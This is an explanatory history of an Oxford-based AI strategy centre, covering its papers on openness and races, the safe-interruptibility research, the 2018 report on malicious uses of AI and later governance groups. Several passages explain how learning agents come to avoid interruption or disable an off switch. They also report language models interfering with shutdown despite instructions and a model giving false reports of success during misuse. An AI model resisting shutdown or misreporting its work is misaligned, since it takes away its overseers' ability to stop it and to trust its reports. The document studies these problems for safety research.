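That doubt matters most for conditional stabilization, which depends on someone recognising the danger in time. Conditional stabilization also conflicts with other desiderata on the list. The authors' examples of stabilisation include a singleton and intensive surveillance, but they also warned that a single actor might take control of the future and that automated surveillance could help a regime survive without public support. They wanted a strong proposal to satisfy every desideratum to a high degree, which these conflicts would make difficult.

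The paper only partly answers the questions FLI had set for the centre. Its desiderata are criteria of a sort, but most describe the outcomes a policy should produce, not practical tests of the kind FLI had suggested. The authors proposed no policies for adoption and wrote that concrete options would "require further work".

In slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) came closer to practical advice. He recommended openness for the time being, named conditional stabilization as a property to aim for, and proposed that trusted leading groups later coordinate or, ideally, pool their research. The groups would also need to be able to stop sharing science and algorithms. These proposals combine his conclusion about openness with the advice to merge drawn from the race model, but he did not explain in the slides who would decide which groups to trust.

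### The other drafts and the two workshops

Kumar described Snyder-Beattie's draft on warning shots and Sandberg's research agenda on information hazards in one sentence each and did not explain their arguments. They are therefore hard to match with later publications, and it is unclear whether either was published. FHI researchers had already written about information hazards. Armstrong and colleagues had used the term for their result about knowledge in races, citing a 2011 paper by Bostrom.

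Participants in the May 2016 workshop on the control problem discussed technical questions, government involvement, how to communicate with the public, and how important AI is compared with other existential risks. They also considered whether countries could develop human-level AI together, the way several governments built the International Space Station. A joint project would reduce the number of competing teams, which is better according to the race model, but it would also give more people access to the secrets, as the British mission to Los Alamos did.

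At the workshop on policies for responsible AI development, participants classified risks and discussed international governance and surveillance in group exercises. Kumar listed the topics of both workshops but gave no conclusions or recommendations from either.

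## What did its technical research on AI safety show?

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI proved mathematically that a human operator can repeatedly interrupt some learning systems without teaching them to avoid interruptions. Their paper drew more press attention than any other SAIRC publication, although the applicants' summary had promised policy work. Jan Leike, the centre's machine learning fellow, worked on the related question of how a learning system should explore an unfamiliar environment.

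### Why a strategy centre did technical work

FHI divided the centre's research into "technical" and "strategic" lines. Its description survives in an undated copy on femtech.health, which must be from June 2016 or later because it mentions a research agenda that Google researchers published that month. The technical line was about building AI systems that stay safe "even when highly capable". FHI's examples were a recent paper with DeepMind, almost certainly Orseau and Armstrong's, and a collaboration with Stanford. The Stanford work was probably Owain Evans's, which had its own FLI grant.

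FHI did not explain there why the two lines of research belonged in one centre, but the strategy papers suggest a reason. Bostrom wanted a leading developer to use its lead for safety work, which helps only if somebody knows what work to do. A government that wanted every powerful AI to have an off switch would need to know whether an AI might learn to get around the switch.

Only FLI's records connect Orseau and Armstrong's paper to the centre. Kumar lists it among the grant's publications under "Armstrong, Stuart, et al.", which leaves out Orseau, the first author. In the paper, Orseau and Armstrong thanked Alexander Tamas, FHI, MIRI and DeepMind, but did not mention SAIRC or FLI. Armstrong listed both FHI and MIRI as his affiliations, and MIRI called him a research associate in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

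### The robot that learns to stay indoors

In reinforcement learning, which Leike had studied for his doctorate, a learner called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state it is in, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward over time. Distant rewards usually count for less than immediate ones.

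Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), described a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. The rewards reflect its owner's preference for the outdoor job. But it rains half of the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. Counting one job at a time, going outside now earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

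The robot has learned to treat the human's interventions as part of its task. In a worse case, an agent that expects to lose reward when it is interrupted might learn to disable the off switch.

The Future of Humanity Institute gave two more practical examples when it announced the paper. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth can pick it up and restart it whenever it leaves the test area, but nobody can do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it. An automated delivery vehicle should not learn to behave differently when somebody is watching.

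Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data to fix this introduces another bias. For example, an operator might stop a vehicle each time it is about to get stuck on a muddy short cut. If the engineers delete those trips, only the trips where the vehicle got through remain, and the short cut looks better than it is.

In 2015 Armstrong had suggested that the designer give the agent a compensating reward, so that it lost nothing through an interruption. He and Orseau now left the agent's observations and rewards alone and instead temporarily took over its actions, as if the agent had decided by itself to behave differently for a while.

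### The formal definition

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- A function *I* gives, for any history of events so far, a number from 0 to 1 for whether someone should interrupt the agent. It might be 1 when a robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal.
- An interruption policy determines what the agent does during the interruption, such as stepping back or stopping.
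- A number *θ* (theta), also from 0 to 1, limits how often an interruption takes effect.

The probability that the agent takes a given action is then

The probability that an interruptible agent takes an action is *θ* × *I* × (the action's probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − *θ* × *I*) × (its probability under the agent's own policy).

If *I* is 1 and *θ* is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten and its own policy otherwise. The designers build *θ* into the agent. It is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it.

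Orseau and Armstrong needed an off switch that sometimes fails. If an interruption stopped the robot every time it approached a certain door, the robot would never find out what was behind the door and might never learn the best policy. They therefore let *θ*, the probability that an interruption takes effect, start below 1 and rise towards 1.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for every *I* and every interruption policy, some such schedule for *θ* lets it learn to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. The test is to compare the reward the agent could expect if interruptions stopped at some late moment with that of a perfect agent starting from the same position. The strong version of the definition requires the difference to shrink to zero as that moment gets later, while the weak version requires this only of the average difference over time.

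The definition of safe interruptibility doesn't require an agent to earn much reward while people are still interrupting it, so a safely interruptible agent may earn less during that period than one that avoids interruptions.

### A worked example

Orseau and Armstrong used a two-state example to show that an agent can be optimal and yet fail their test. The example can be pictured as a robot that starts at a door. It can stay in for a reward of 0.9, or go out into the yard for a reward of 1. In the yard it can do a job for another 1 and return to the door. If an operator interrupts it there, it earns 0 for that step and also returns to the door. Each step of delay halves a reward's value.

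Someone who counts the interruptions as part of the task would value the two habits like this:

| Chance of an interruption in the yard | Value of always going out | Value of always staying in | Better habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.80 | Go out |
| 30% | 1.80 | 1.80 | Equal |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.80 | Stay in |
| 100% | 1.33 | 1.80 | Stay in |

With a 50 percent chance of interruption, the robot that stays in earns the most, because it never enters the yard and so is never interrupted. If the operator goes home for good, it still stays in and earns 1.80 instead of 2.00. It fails the test because this loss of 0.20 is permanent. A safely interruptible robot keeps going out, earning 1.67 while the operator is there and the full 2.00 once the operator leaves.

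### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning methods. Both keep a table estimating how good each action is in each state. After every step, they move one estimate towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ only in how they calculate that value. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes.

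Suppose the robot's estimates are already correct for a world without interruptions. Going out is worth 2.0, and staying in is worth 1.9 because the robot could still go out on the next step. In the yard, doing the job is worth 2.0 and the action that an interruption forces on the robot is worth 1.0. The table gives the target for going out.

| Method | Trip without interruption | Trip with interruption | Average if half the trips have one |
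|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sarsa | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Modified Sarsa | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On an interrupted trip, Sarsa adds half of 1.0 to the reward of 1 and gets 1.5. Its average target of 1.75 is below the 1.9 for staying in, so the robot learns to stay in. Q-learning adds half of 2.0 to the reward and gets 2.0, so its estimate does not change. It uses 2.0 because doing the job was the best action available in the yard, even though the operator prevented it.

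Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including when it is interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this problem with a small change. When an interruption forces an action on the agent, the modified Sarsa replaces that action in its calculation with one its own policy would have picked. The table leaves out the occasional random actions that both methods take to explore, which become rarer over time.

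### An ideal agent that doesn't resist

Q-learning and Sarsa need strong assumptions about the world, so Orseau and Armstrong also considered a far more capable agent. Some writers, including Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, had worried that a very intelligent agent would resist being switched off because it would then expect less reward. Armstrong, who worked for Bostrom, and Orseau gave a counter-example to the claim that every such agent must resist.

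AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, is a theoretical planner that considers every world a computer could simulate. It was unsuitable because its initial assumptions can keep it from learning the best behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong instead chose an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had described in 2011. This agent has a list of all computable worlds in which nothing happens by chance. It assumes that the first world on the list that fits its experience is the real one, and acts as well as possible in that world. From time to time it acts at random for a while to test that assumption.

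As the agent gathers evidence, it moves down the list and never goes past the true world, because no evidence can contradict it. But the agent may stop early, at a false world that it never gets the chance to refute. To refute one, it may need a long stretch of random behaviour without interruption, and such stretches become rare as *θ* approaches 1. Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often and proved that enough of these stretches would still occur.

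The original agent would have needed a schedule for *θ* that the paper called "unsatisfyingly slow". Under that schedule, it would obey about 62 percent of interruptions after a million steps. The modified agent would obey about 93 percent. The modified agent meets the weak version of the definition, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa meet the strong one.

No computer could run this agent. The proof shows that an agent can be highly capable without resisting interruption, but it doesn't show that the capable systems people actually build will accept interruption as readily.

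### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that rewards stay within fixed limits. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and gradually stop acting at random. These are the usual conditions for proving that such methods work at all, but few real environments meet them. For example, a robot that drives off a cliff cannot return to the top.

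The proofs also concern only the long run. They don't give the number of steps an agent needs before its bias becomes small, and Orseau and Armstrong ran no experiments. Their schedules for *θ* show how long this might take. In one, an agent may have a 90 percent chance of obeying an interruption on its hundredth visit to a state and a 99 percent chance on its ten-thousandth. Designers can choose a constant that makes the agent more obedient from the start, but it then learns more slowly what it would have found without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether *θ* could rise faster.

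More fundamentally, they assumed that the designer had already written the correct reward function. Their method keeps interruptions from distorting a good goal. The operator can also stop an agent with a bad goal, but the agent will pursue that goal again as soon as the interruption ends. A safely interruptible agent also has no reason to protect its off switch. It acts as if nobody will ever use the switch, so it might break it by accident if the wiring were in its way.

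They also noted that some interruptions should influence an agent. If its owner switches it off at two o'clock every night, it should finish or secure its work before then. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

Kumar reported that hundreds of press articles covered the paper. Several newspapers called the idea Google's "big red button", which missed the point. A switch is easy to install, but it is hard to stop a learning system from adapting to its use.

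### What Leike published in 2016

Leike's prize-winning paper, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), was not a product of the centre. It dates from February 2016 and lists his affiliation as the Australian National University. The same theorem is in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

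Thompson sampling is a way of deciding when to explore. The agent picks one possible world at random, favoring the ones it considers more likely, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then picks again. For example, a commuter who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new road is faster would drive it on about 30 percent of days until she found out. If she always followed her best guess, she might never try it. Even an agent that plans perfectly given its beliefs can explore too little to correct a bad starting assumption.

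Leike and his co-authors proved that Thompson sampling overcomes this in a very wide range of environments, including ones the agent can only partly observe. In the long run, its expected reward approaches the best available. As in the definition of safe interruptibility, this means the best available from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a pit meets the standard if it does as well as possible there. They also proved the stronger result that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average loss per step goes to zero.

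*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) dealt with several agents that learn about one another. An agent can learn to predict the others only if its initial beliefs give some chance, a "grain of truth", to what they are actually doing. This is hard to arrange because the best reply to the policies an agent considers possible may not be one of those policies, and the other agents may be using it. Leike again gave the Australian university as his affiliation.

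The three authors built a list that includes every policy a computer can carry out, along with the best replies. They used a theoretical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program asks what it is about to do and would then do the opposite, the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. Agents that use Thompson sampling with this list end up close to a Nash equilibrium, as the teams in the race model did.

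*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) was the only paper from that year on which Leike gave FHI as his affiliation. He thanked his colleagues at FHI but named neither SAIRC nor FLI, so the paper's tie to the centre is his post there. He proposed a measure of how much exploring an agent still has to do. It is the average error in the agent's estimates of the value of the best policy for each world it considers possible, with likelier worlds given more weight.

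Suppose an agent knows that lever A pays 0.6. Lever B pays either 1 or 0, with equal chances, so the agent estimates it at 0.5. If B pays 1, the best policy is to pull B, and the agent's estimate of that policy is wrong by 0.5. If B pays 0, the best policy is to pull A, and the estimate is right. The exploration potential is the average of these two errors, 0.25. One pull of B reduces it to zero. A third lever that pays either 0.1 or 0.2 would add nothing, because it is never the best choice. An agent guided by a measure that counts all information equally would investigate that lever too.

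Leike proved that an agent whose exploration potential falls to zero can learn to act optimally. He also proved that, under an extra condition, any agent that learns to act optimally must have brought its exploration potential to zero. In his simulation of a choice among four levers, an agent that always acted to reduce its exploration potential did better than one standard method after 10,000 steps, but worse than Thompson sampling. He warned that such an agent would generally do badly in more complicated worlds.

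Leike did not mention safety in the paper or connect its subject to interruptions. The subject is still relevant to them, because Orseau and Armstrong's proofs work only if an agent explores enough despite being interrupted.

When the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Leike, it announced two projects that were closer to the centre's purpose, one on missing rewards and the other on the "Jekyll-and-Hyde problem". FHI gave no titles for either, and it is unclear whether they led to papers of their own. *Exploration Potential* touches on rare rewards, but of the kind in video games where points are hard to find.

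| Subject of the 2016 paper | Named in | Affiliation of the FHI researcher | Connection to SAIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting agents safely | Orseau and Armstrong | FHI and MIRI | On FLI's list for the grant |
| Thompson sampling | Leike and colleagues | Australian National University | None beyond Leike's later post |
| Agents that learn about one another | Leike and colleagues | Australian National University | Credited by FLI to another grant |
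| Exploration potential | Leike | FHI | Written while he was SAIRC's fellow |

### Later work on interruption

In 2017 other researchers extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at the same time. This is harder, because an agent that nobody interrupts can still learn from what happens to the others.

That year DeepMind, where Leike then worked, also released a set of small grid-based games for testing the safety of learning agents. In one, the agent has to cross a square where an interruption may stop it, but it can first step on a button that disables the interruption. The designers judged the agent by a score it could not see, so it could collect plenty of reward and still fail. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but argued that the same is likely in real situations where safety matters, and that better learning methods could cope with it. Neither of the two advanced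 agents they tested solved the set of games satisfactorily.

In tests during 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The 2016 theorems do not cover this behaviour because they concern what an agent learns from many interruptions, whereas a language model can work out from a written description what a shutdown would prevent.

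## How did a 2017 workshop lead to the report on malicious uses of AI?

In February 2017, 36 people met in Oxford for a SAIRC workshop on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented conclusions from the workshop and later research. Most of the report's 26 authors worked for neither FHI nor CSER, so it is better described as a result of the centre's workshop than as a publication of the centre.

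The grant application had already named "bad actors" as one source of danger, but the centre's technical papers had dealt with machines that do harm without anyone intending it.

### How the workshop came about

The Future of Humanity Institute announced Brundage's appointment in 2016 and listed four topics for his modelling and scenario planning: openness, the use of AI for "malicious or oppressive purposes", whether power would end up with one actor or several, and international governance. The February workshop was about malicious use. The scenario workshop that Brundage ran in the spring of 2017 was probably a separate event.

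Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, chaired the February workshop with Brundage. Soon after the report came out, he said in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Navigating AI Safety* that people were already studying particular kinds of misuse. Some were worried about automated hacking after the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in which programs attacked and defended computer systems on their own. Others were studying autonomous weapons. But nobody seemed to be asking what AI made possible across all these fields, and AI researchers had too little contact with specialists in computer security or politics.

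Oxford and Cambridge each supplied a chair for the workshop, FHI hosted it, and the Leverhulme Centre helped to organise it. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers invited experts in counter-terrorism and law enforcement as well as AI.

On the first day, specialists gave talks on computer security, AI and robotics. Participants then split into groups to discuss the dangers, and afterwards the defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which defences looked useful and feasible. Brundage and Avin led the drafting and sent the draft to all the participants and some outside experts.

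The workshop followed Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they hear but not say who said it, so there is no public record of who argued for what. The list of participants includes Leike, Ord, Armstrong and Flynn, but not Bostrom.

### Whose report was it?

The report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). Seven gave FHI as an affiliation and four gave CSER. The other 15 included three people from OpenAI, two from the security company Endgame and two from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ten of the 26 had not attended the workshop.

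The report's title page lists FHI, CSER, OpenAI, the Center for a New American Security and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It does not list SAIRC. It lists Brundage under FHI and Arizona State University.

The report acknowledges support "in part by a grant from the Future of Life Institute" but does not say which grant. It was probably Bostrom's. Owain Evans, one of the authors, also had an FLI grant, but his was for research on inferring human values, and the Future of Humanity Institute's review of 2016 called the February event a SAIRC workshop. The report names no other funder and does not say who paid for the workshop.

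Several organisations have since counted the report as their own work. GovAI, the Governance of AI Program at FHI, listed it among its 2018 outputs. *Academic papers*, a list of publications from a Cambridge research group on AI, describes it as a collaboration between four Cambridge researchers, OpenAI, FHI and the Washington think tank. FHI announced it as a report "involving several of our researchers". These descriptions are fair, but none mentions SAIRC.

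The centre created the post that brought Brundage to Oxford, held the workshop and probably paid some of the costs. These contributions were substantial, but they don't make the whole report the centre's work.

### What makes AI useful to an attacker

The report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. It was also limited to cases where somebody intentionally used an AI system, or tampered with one, to undermine the security of another person or group. The requirement of intent excluded accidents, unemployment, and competition between developers who cut safety work, for which the report cited the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The report therefore left out most of the long-term questions the centre had been set up to study.

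Within these limits they identified six properties of AI that matter for security.

| Property | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| It has both good and bad uses | A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives | Researchers cannot simply avoid work that others could misuse |
| It is cheap to run and easy to copy | One face recognition system can watch many cameras | More attackers, more attacks and more targets |
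| It can exceed human ability | Software can imitate a particular person's voice | Attacks that no person could carry out unaided |
| It puts distance between attacker and victim | An assassin who uses an autonomous weapon need not be present | More people may be willing to attack, and they are harder to identify |
| It spreads quickly | Other groups reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks | Methods soon reach people with few resources |
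| It has weaknesses of its own | A slightly altered image of a stop sign can fool a driverless car | Attackers can target the AI systems that others rely on |

The authors inferred from these properties that existing threats would expand, that new threats would appear, and that the typical attack would be more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

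The report's main example of an expanding threat was "spear phishing", or fraud using personalised messages. Ordinary fraudulent emails go to millions of people and fool very few of them. A personalised message works much better, but somebody has to study the victim first, so criminals have saved that effort for valuable targets.

In an invented example, a personalised attempt costs $50 in labour and succeeds one time in ten, so it is profitable only if the victim is worth more than $500. If software studies the victim instead and the cost falls to 50 cents, the threshold falls to $5. Criminals can then profit from targeting people who were previously not worth their time. Avin made the same point in the podcast about himself and his interviewer. He cited an experiment in which software from the security company ZeroFox wrote tailored messages on Twitter, and recalled that about 30 percent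 of recipients had clicked on the link.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicts that distance from their targets will make people more willing to attack. Military drone operators see their targets only on a screen, yet many develop post-traumatic stress. If a machine also chose the target and the moment, the psychological restraint on killing could weaken further. This inference is plausible, but the report has no direct evidence about attackers.

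### Three kinds of security

The report divides security into digital, physical and political, and illustrates each with short fictional stories.

In the main digital story, large companies use machine learning to find flaws in their own software, which makes their systems safer. Within a year or two, criminals have the same technique. They hold hundreds of millions of older devices to ransom, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. The emergency response then breaks millions more devices. Companies that can afford updates do fairly well, but people with old phones do not.

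*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave a more restrained account of the real situation. Its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, although 62 percent of those surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. The program that won the Cyber Grand Challenge did poorly against human experts. Defenders already used AI to detect spam and malicious software.

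They were more worried about physical attacks in the near term, because weapons were becoming cheaper faster than defences. An airport can afford to detect and intercept drones, but protecting a crowded street this way usually costs too much. In the report's story about a physical attack, a cleaning robot kills a German finance minister. Investigators trace the robot to a shop where the buyer paid cash, and then run out of leads. They saw manufacturers as one useful point of control, since one company, DJI, had about 70 percent of the world market for consumer drones.

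Political security means a society's ability to debate truthfully and freely and to make legitimate decisions. The authors worried about surveillance, targeted propaganda and forged recordings, especially under authoritarian governments. Forgeries can cause damage without convincing anyone, because if people stop trusting recordings altogether, a guilty politician can dismiss a real one as fake.

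In the political story, a man called Avinash writes angry posts about the government, buys materials for a protest and is detained because a computer has flagged him as a threat. The police officer tells him he can't argue with 99.9 percent accuracy. He could, because if a system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people in a city of a million, where there may be only a handful of real attackers.

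The authors did not decide whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. They expected computers to be easier to protect than people, because a software update can't fix human gullibility. They thought the worst attacks, such as one on a nuclear or chemical weapons facility, were the least likely, since governments and large firms would get the best defences first. Small businesses and individuals would depend on large technology companies for protection, which would give those companies even more data and power.

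### What the authors recommended

They made four general recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers should take the harmful uses of their work seriously, let them influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee a danger.
3. The field should adopt good practice from subjects with more experience of such problems, especially computer security.
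4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses, ethicists and the public.

The first two respond to a problem workshop participants described. Politicians who do not understand AI may write bad rules, and researchers who fear bad rules or a tarnished reputation may avoid the subject. Each group's behaviour gives the other a reason to continue.

The third recommendation is the most concrete. Participants clearly favoured "red teaming", in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. They also favoured telling a product's maker about a flaw privately, so that the maker can repair it before criminals learn of it. They were much more sceptical about mathematical proofs that a complex AI system is safe.

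FLI had asked its centre to compare policies and identify the best ones, but the report does not do this. The authors wrote that they wanted to draw attention to areas for investigation rather than make "highly specific technical or policy proposals that may not be viable". The second appendix is mostly questions, such as whether developers should pay outsiders who find flaws in AI systems, and whether makers of AI chips could build in protection against copying. The report is a thorough research agenda, which is what the workshop had voted for, but it is less useful to an official who has to make a decision.

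### The argument over publication

The most contentious proposals concerned openness. The authors suggested investigating three arrangements:

- Researchers could assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and then decide how much detail to release.
- A company could let customers use a system over the internet without giving them the system itself.
- Trusted organisations could share sensitive results only with one another.

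Bostrom had reached similar ideas because he worried about races in the last stage before superintelligence. Brundage and colleagues feared instead that publication would equip criminals. This could happen with ordinary systems and within five years, so their argument applies much earlier than his and does not depend on a race.

An obvious objection is that secrecy harms honest researchers more than determined attackers. The report accepted much of this. It stressed the benefits of openness and doubted that restricting code would work on its own, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could use spies. Ord had drawn the same lesson about spies from the atomic bomb. Restrictions might still stop less capable attackers. The report also warned that companies should not cite fear of misuse when their real motive was commercial.

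In the podcast Avin said that the answer was probably not heavy-handed regulation. He thought AI might turn out to be like electricity, which people can also use to do harm. Vetting every customer before connecting them to the grid would be extreme, because people gain so much from electricity.

The argument became practical in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text-writing model GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. Brundage had joined the company by then, and he, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had all co-written the 2018 report, were among those who signed the announcement. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of making its claims impossible to check. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was the first prominent test of holding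 back a language model, and the model proved less dangerous than the announcement had suggested.

At Cambridge, Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya wrote two papers about the same problem in 2019. One was about how researchers working on artificial images, sound and video might release their results.

### Were the scenarios too speculative?

Press coverage focused on the most alarming possibilities. The technology news site Silicon UK, for example, highlighted rogue states, criminals and lone-wolf attackers. Officials also took an interest, and Avin presented the report to the British Cabinet Office, the Dutch Embassy and an American national laboratory.

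The authors said that they did not intend the report's stories as definitive forecasts, and that some might not be technically possible within five years, but that other misuses were already happening on a small scale. They disagreed on many points, but argued that this "should not paralyse us from taking precautionary action today".

That is a reasonable defence of early preparation, and it resembles the case SAIRC's applicants had made for the centre. It is a weaker defence of the stories, because the authors gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a story that failed to come true counts against them, or which danger the report implies should be funded first.

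### What has happened since

The more general forecasts are easier to check. One was that AI would let more people carry out cyberattacks and let existing attackers carry out more. Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei co-founded in 2021, described examples of both in 2025. In August it reported that a single criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

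These accounts come from the company whose product was misused, and outsiders have little evidence to check them against. If accurate, they closely match the forecast. The attacks still needed some human direction, and in the November case the model sometimes produced false reports of success.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted that impersonation would improve until software could "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes of his colleagues.

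The political forecasts are harder to judge, because a fake can be convincing without changing anything. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won as a write-in candidate.

All four cases came after February 2023, when the report's five-year horizon ended. The report seems to have been right about the direction and somewhat early about the date. But it also warned that investigators might be unable to tell attacks that used AI from those that relied on human labour or simple automation, so earlier cases may have gone unrecognised.

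## Which later AI governance groups grew out of it?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now an independent organisation in London, has the best claim to be SAIRC's successor. It began as FHI's Governance of AI Program. FHI had moved its AI policy work into this new programme by the time the malicious-use report appeared in early 2018. In Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme share people and subjects with SAIRC, but there is no good evidence that either grew out of it.

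| Group | Start | Main link to SAIRC | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Politics of AI Research Group, Yale | 2016 | On FLI's list of projects for the grant | Direct |
| Governance of AI Program, Oxford | 2017 | Same institute, with SAIRC's director as co-director | Direct |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2018, independent since 2021 | Successor to the Yale and Oxford groups | Direct, through those two groups |
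| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Announced in December 2015 | Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop both centres, and Bostrom led its Oxford branch | Shared people |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility, Cambridge | Unclear | Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it | Shared people and subject |

### From Yale to Oxford

In 2016 Flynn, FHI's research project manager, was helping Dafoe, then at Yale, to set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group. Kumar lists this as an ongoing project under SAIRC's grant. The group planned to study rivalry between states, the politics of AI inside them and ways of keeping peace between great powers. It would also make forecasts and track national investment in AI. GovAI places the group at Yale and names it as one of its two predecessors. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a founding member of the group.

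The other predecessor is the Oxford programme, which Dafoe came to FHI to establish in 2017. Sandberg illustrates its launch with a photograph of nine people, including Bostrom, Dafoe, Flynn and Garfinkel, and reports that it eventually became FHI's largest team.

The claim that FHI's AI governance programme grew out of SAIRC comes from FLI. In *Governing AI*, Creighton (2018) called it the primary research programme to have evolved from the centre and named Bostrom and Dafoe as its co-directors. FLI published her article on 30 August 2018 and also added its text to Kumar's page on the grant, which is why a page dated September 2016 describes a programme that FHI launched in 2017.

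There is good evidence for FLI's claim that the programme grew out of SAIRC. Bostrom directed SAIRC and then co-directed the programme, Flynn worked on both, and the Yale group was on the grant's list of projects while SAIRC was still active. But FLI had paid for SAIRC and had an interest in tracing a successful programme back to its grant, and GovAI's own history starts with the groups at Yale and Oxford and leaves SAIRC out. FHI also did not simply rename SAIRC, since Dafoe, who led the new programme, was a Yale professor whom FHI never announced as a SAIRC appointee.

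### The programme's first reports

The Governance of AI Program published Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in March 2018. Ding compared China and the United States on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and combined the results into an index of each country's AI potential. China scored 17 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in access to data. Sandberg credits Ding with correcting several widespread misconceptions about the competition between the two countries.

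An index like this depends heavily on which measures its author includes, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact ratio. The result is relevant to SAIRC's work on races because Ord had expected news of a distant rival to slow a race and news of a close one to speed it up.

Other researchers in the programme studied how private companies and governments would deal with each other, because companies were the only prominent organisations that had declared an ambition to build human-level AI. The team also modelled races to develop AI and mapped where the world's AI talent and computer hardware were.

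Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme, told Creighton, "We don't have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term." FLI published this a day before the last possible end date of its grant to SAIRC. The grant applicants had promised to develop policies for governments and industry to enact.

### What carried over from 2015

Dafoe drafted a research agenda for the new field in July 2017 and released the first full version, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), on 27 August 2018. In it he thanked about 40 people, including Bostrom, Ord, Flynn, Leike, Brundage and Snyder-Beattie, who had all worked for SAIRC or on its projects.

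He divided AI governance into three parts and compared the field to planning a new city. Research on the "technical landscape" is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on "AI politics" is like working out what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might hinder one another. Research on "ideal governance" is like drawing up a master plan that all of them could accept.

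The agenda is meant to prepare for a situation in which a leading laboratory realises that, with a big push, it could probably develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as lie detection, hacking or military strategy. In this scenario, nobody knows which abilities would come first, how to make them safe or what the laboratory should do with them. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out beforehand what advice to give the laboratory and its government.

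Bostrom's paper on openness also discussed a leading developer close to the end, and most of SAIRC's other questions reappear too. The left-hand column below is based on the applicants' summary and the research areas Kumar lists for the grant.

| SAIRC's question | Where Dafoe took it up | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Will rivals cut safety work to finish first? | Race dynamics, and ways to avoid or end a race | States race as well as laboratories |
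| When might dangerous systems arrive? | Measuring, modelling and forecasting progress | Forecasting became a research topic of its own |
| What might "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments do? | Surveillance, repression and persuasion | The main fear is a dictatorship that nobody can remove |
| Should developers publish their methods? | "Control, closing, and securitization" | A government might impose secrecy |
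| Will one actor hold decisive power, or several? | Several sections | Competition itself became a source of catastrophic risk |
| What should policy aim for? | Ideal governance | It became one of the three main parts |
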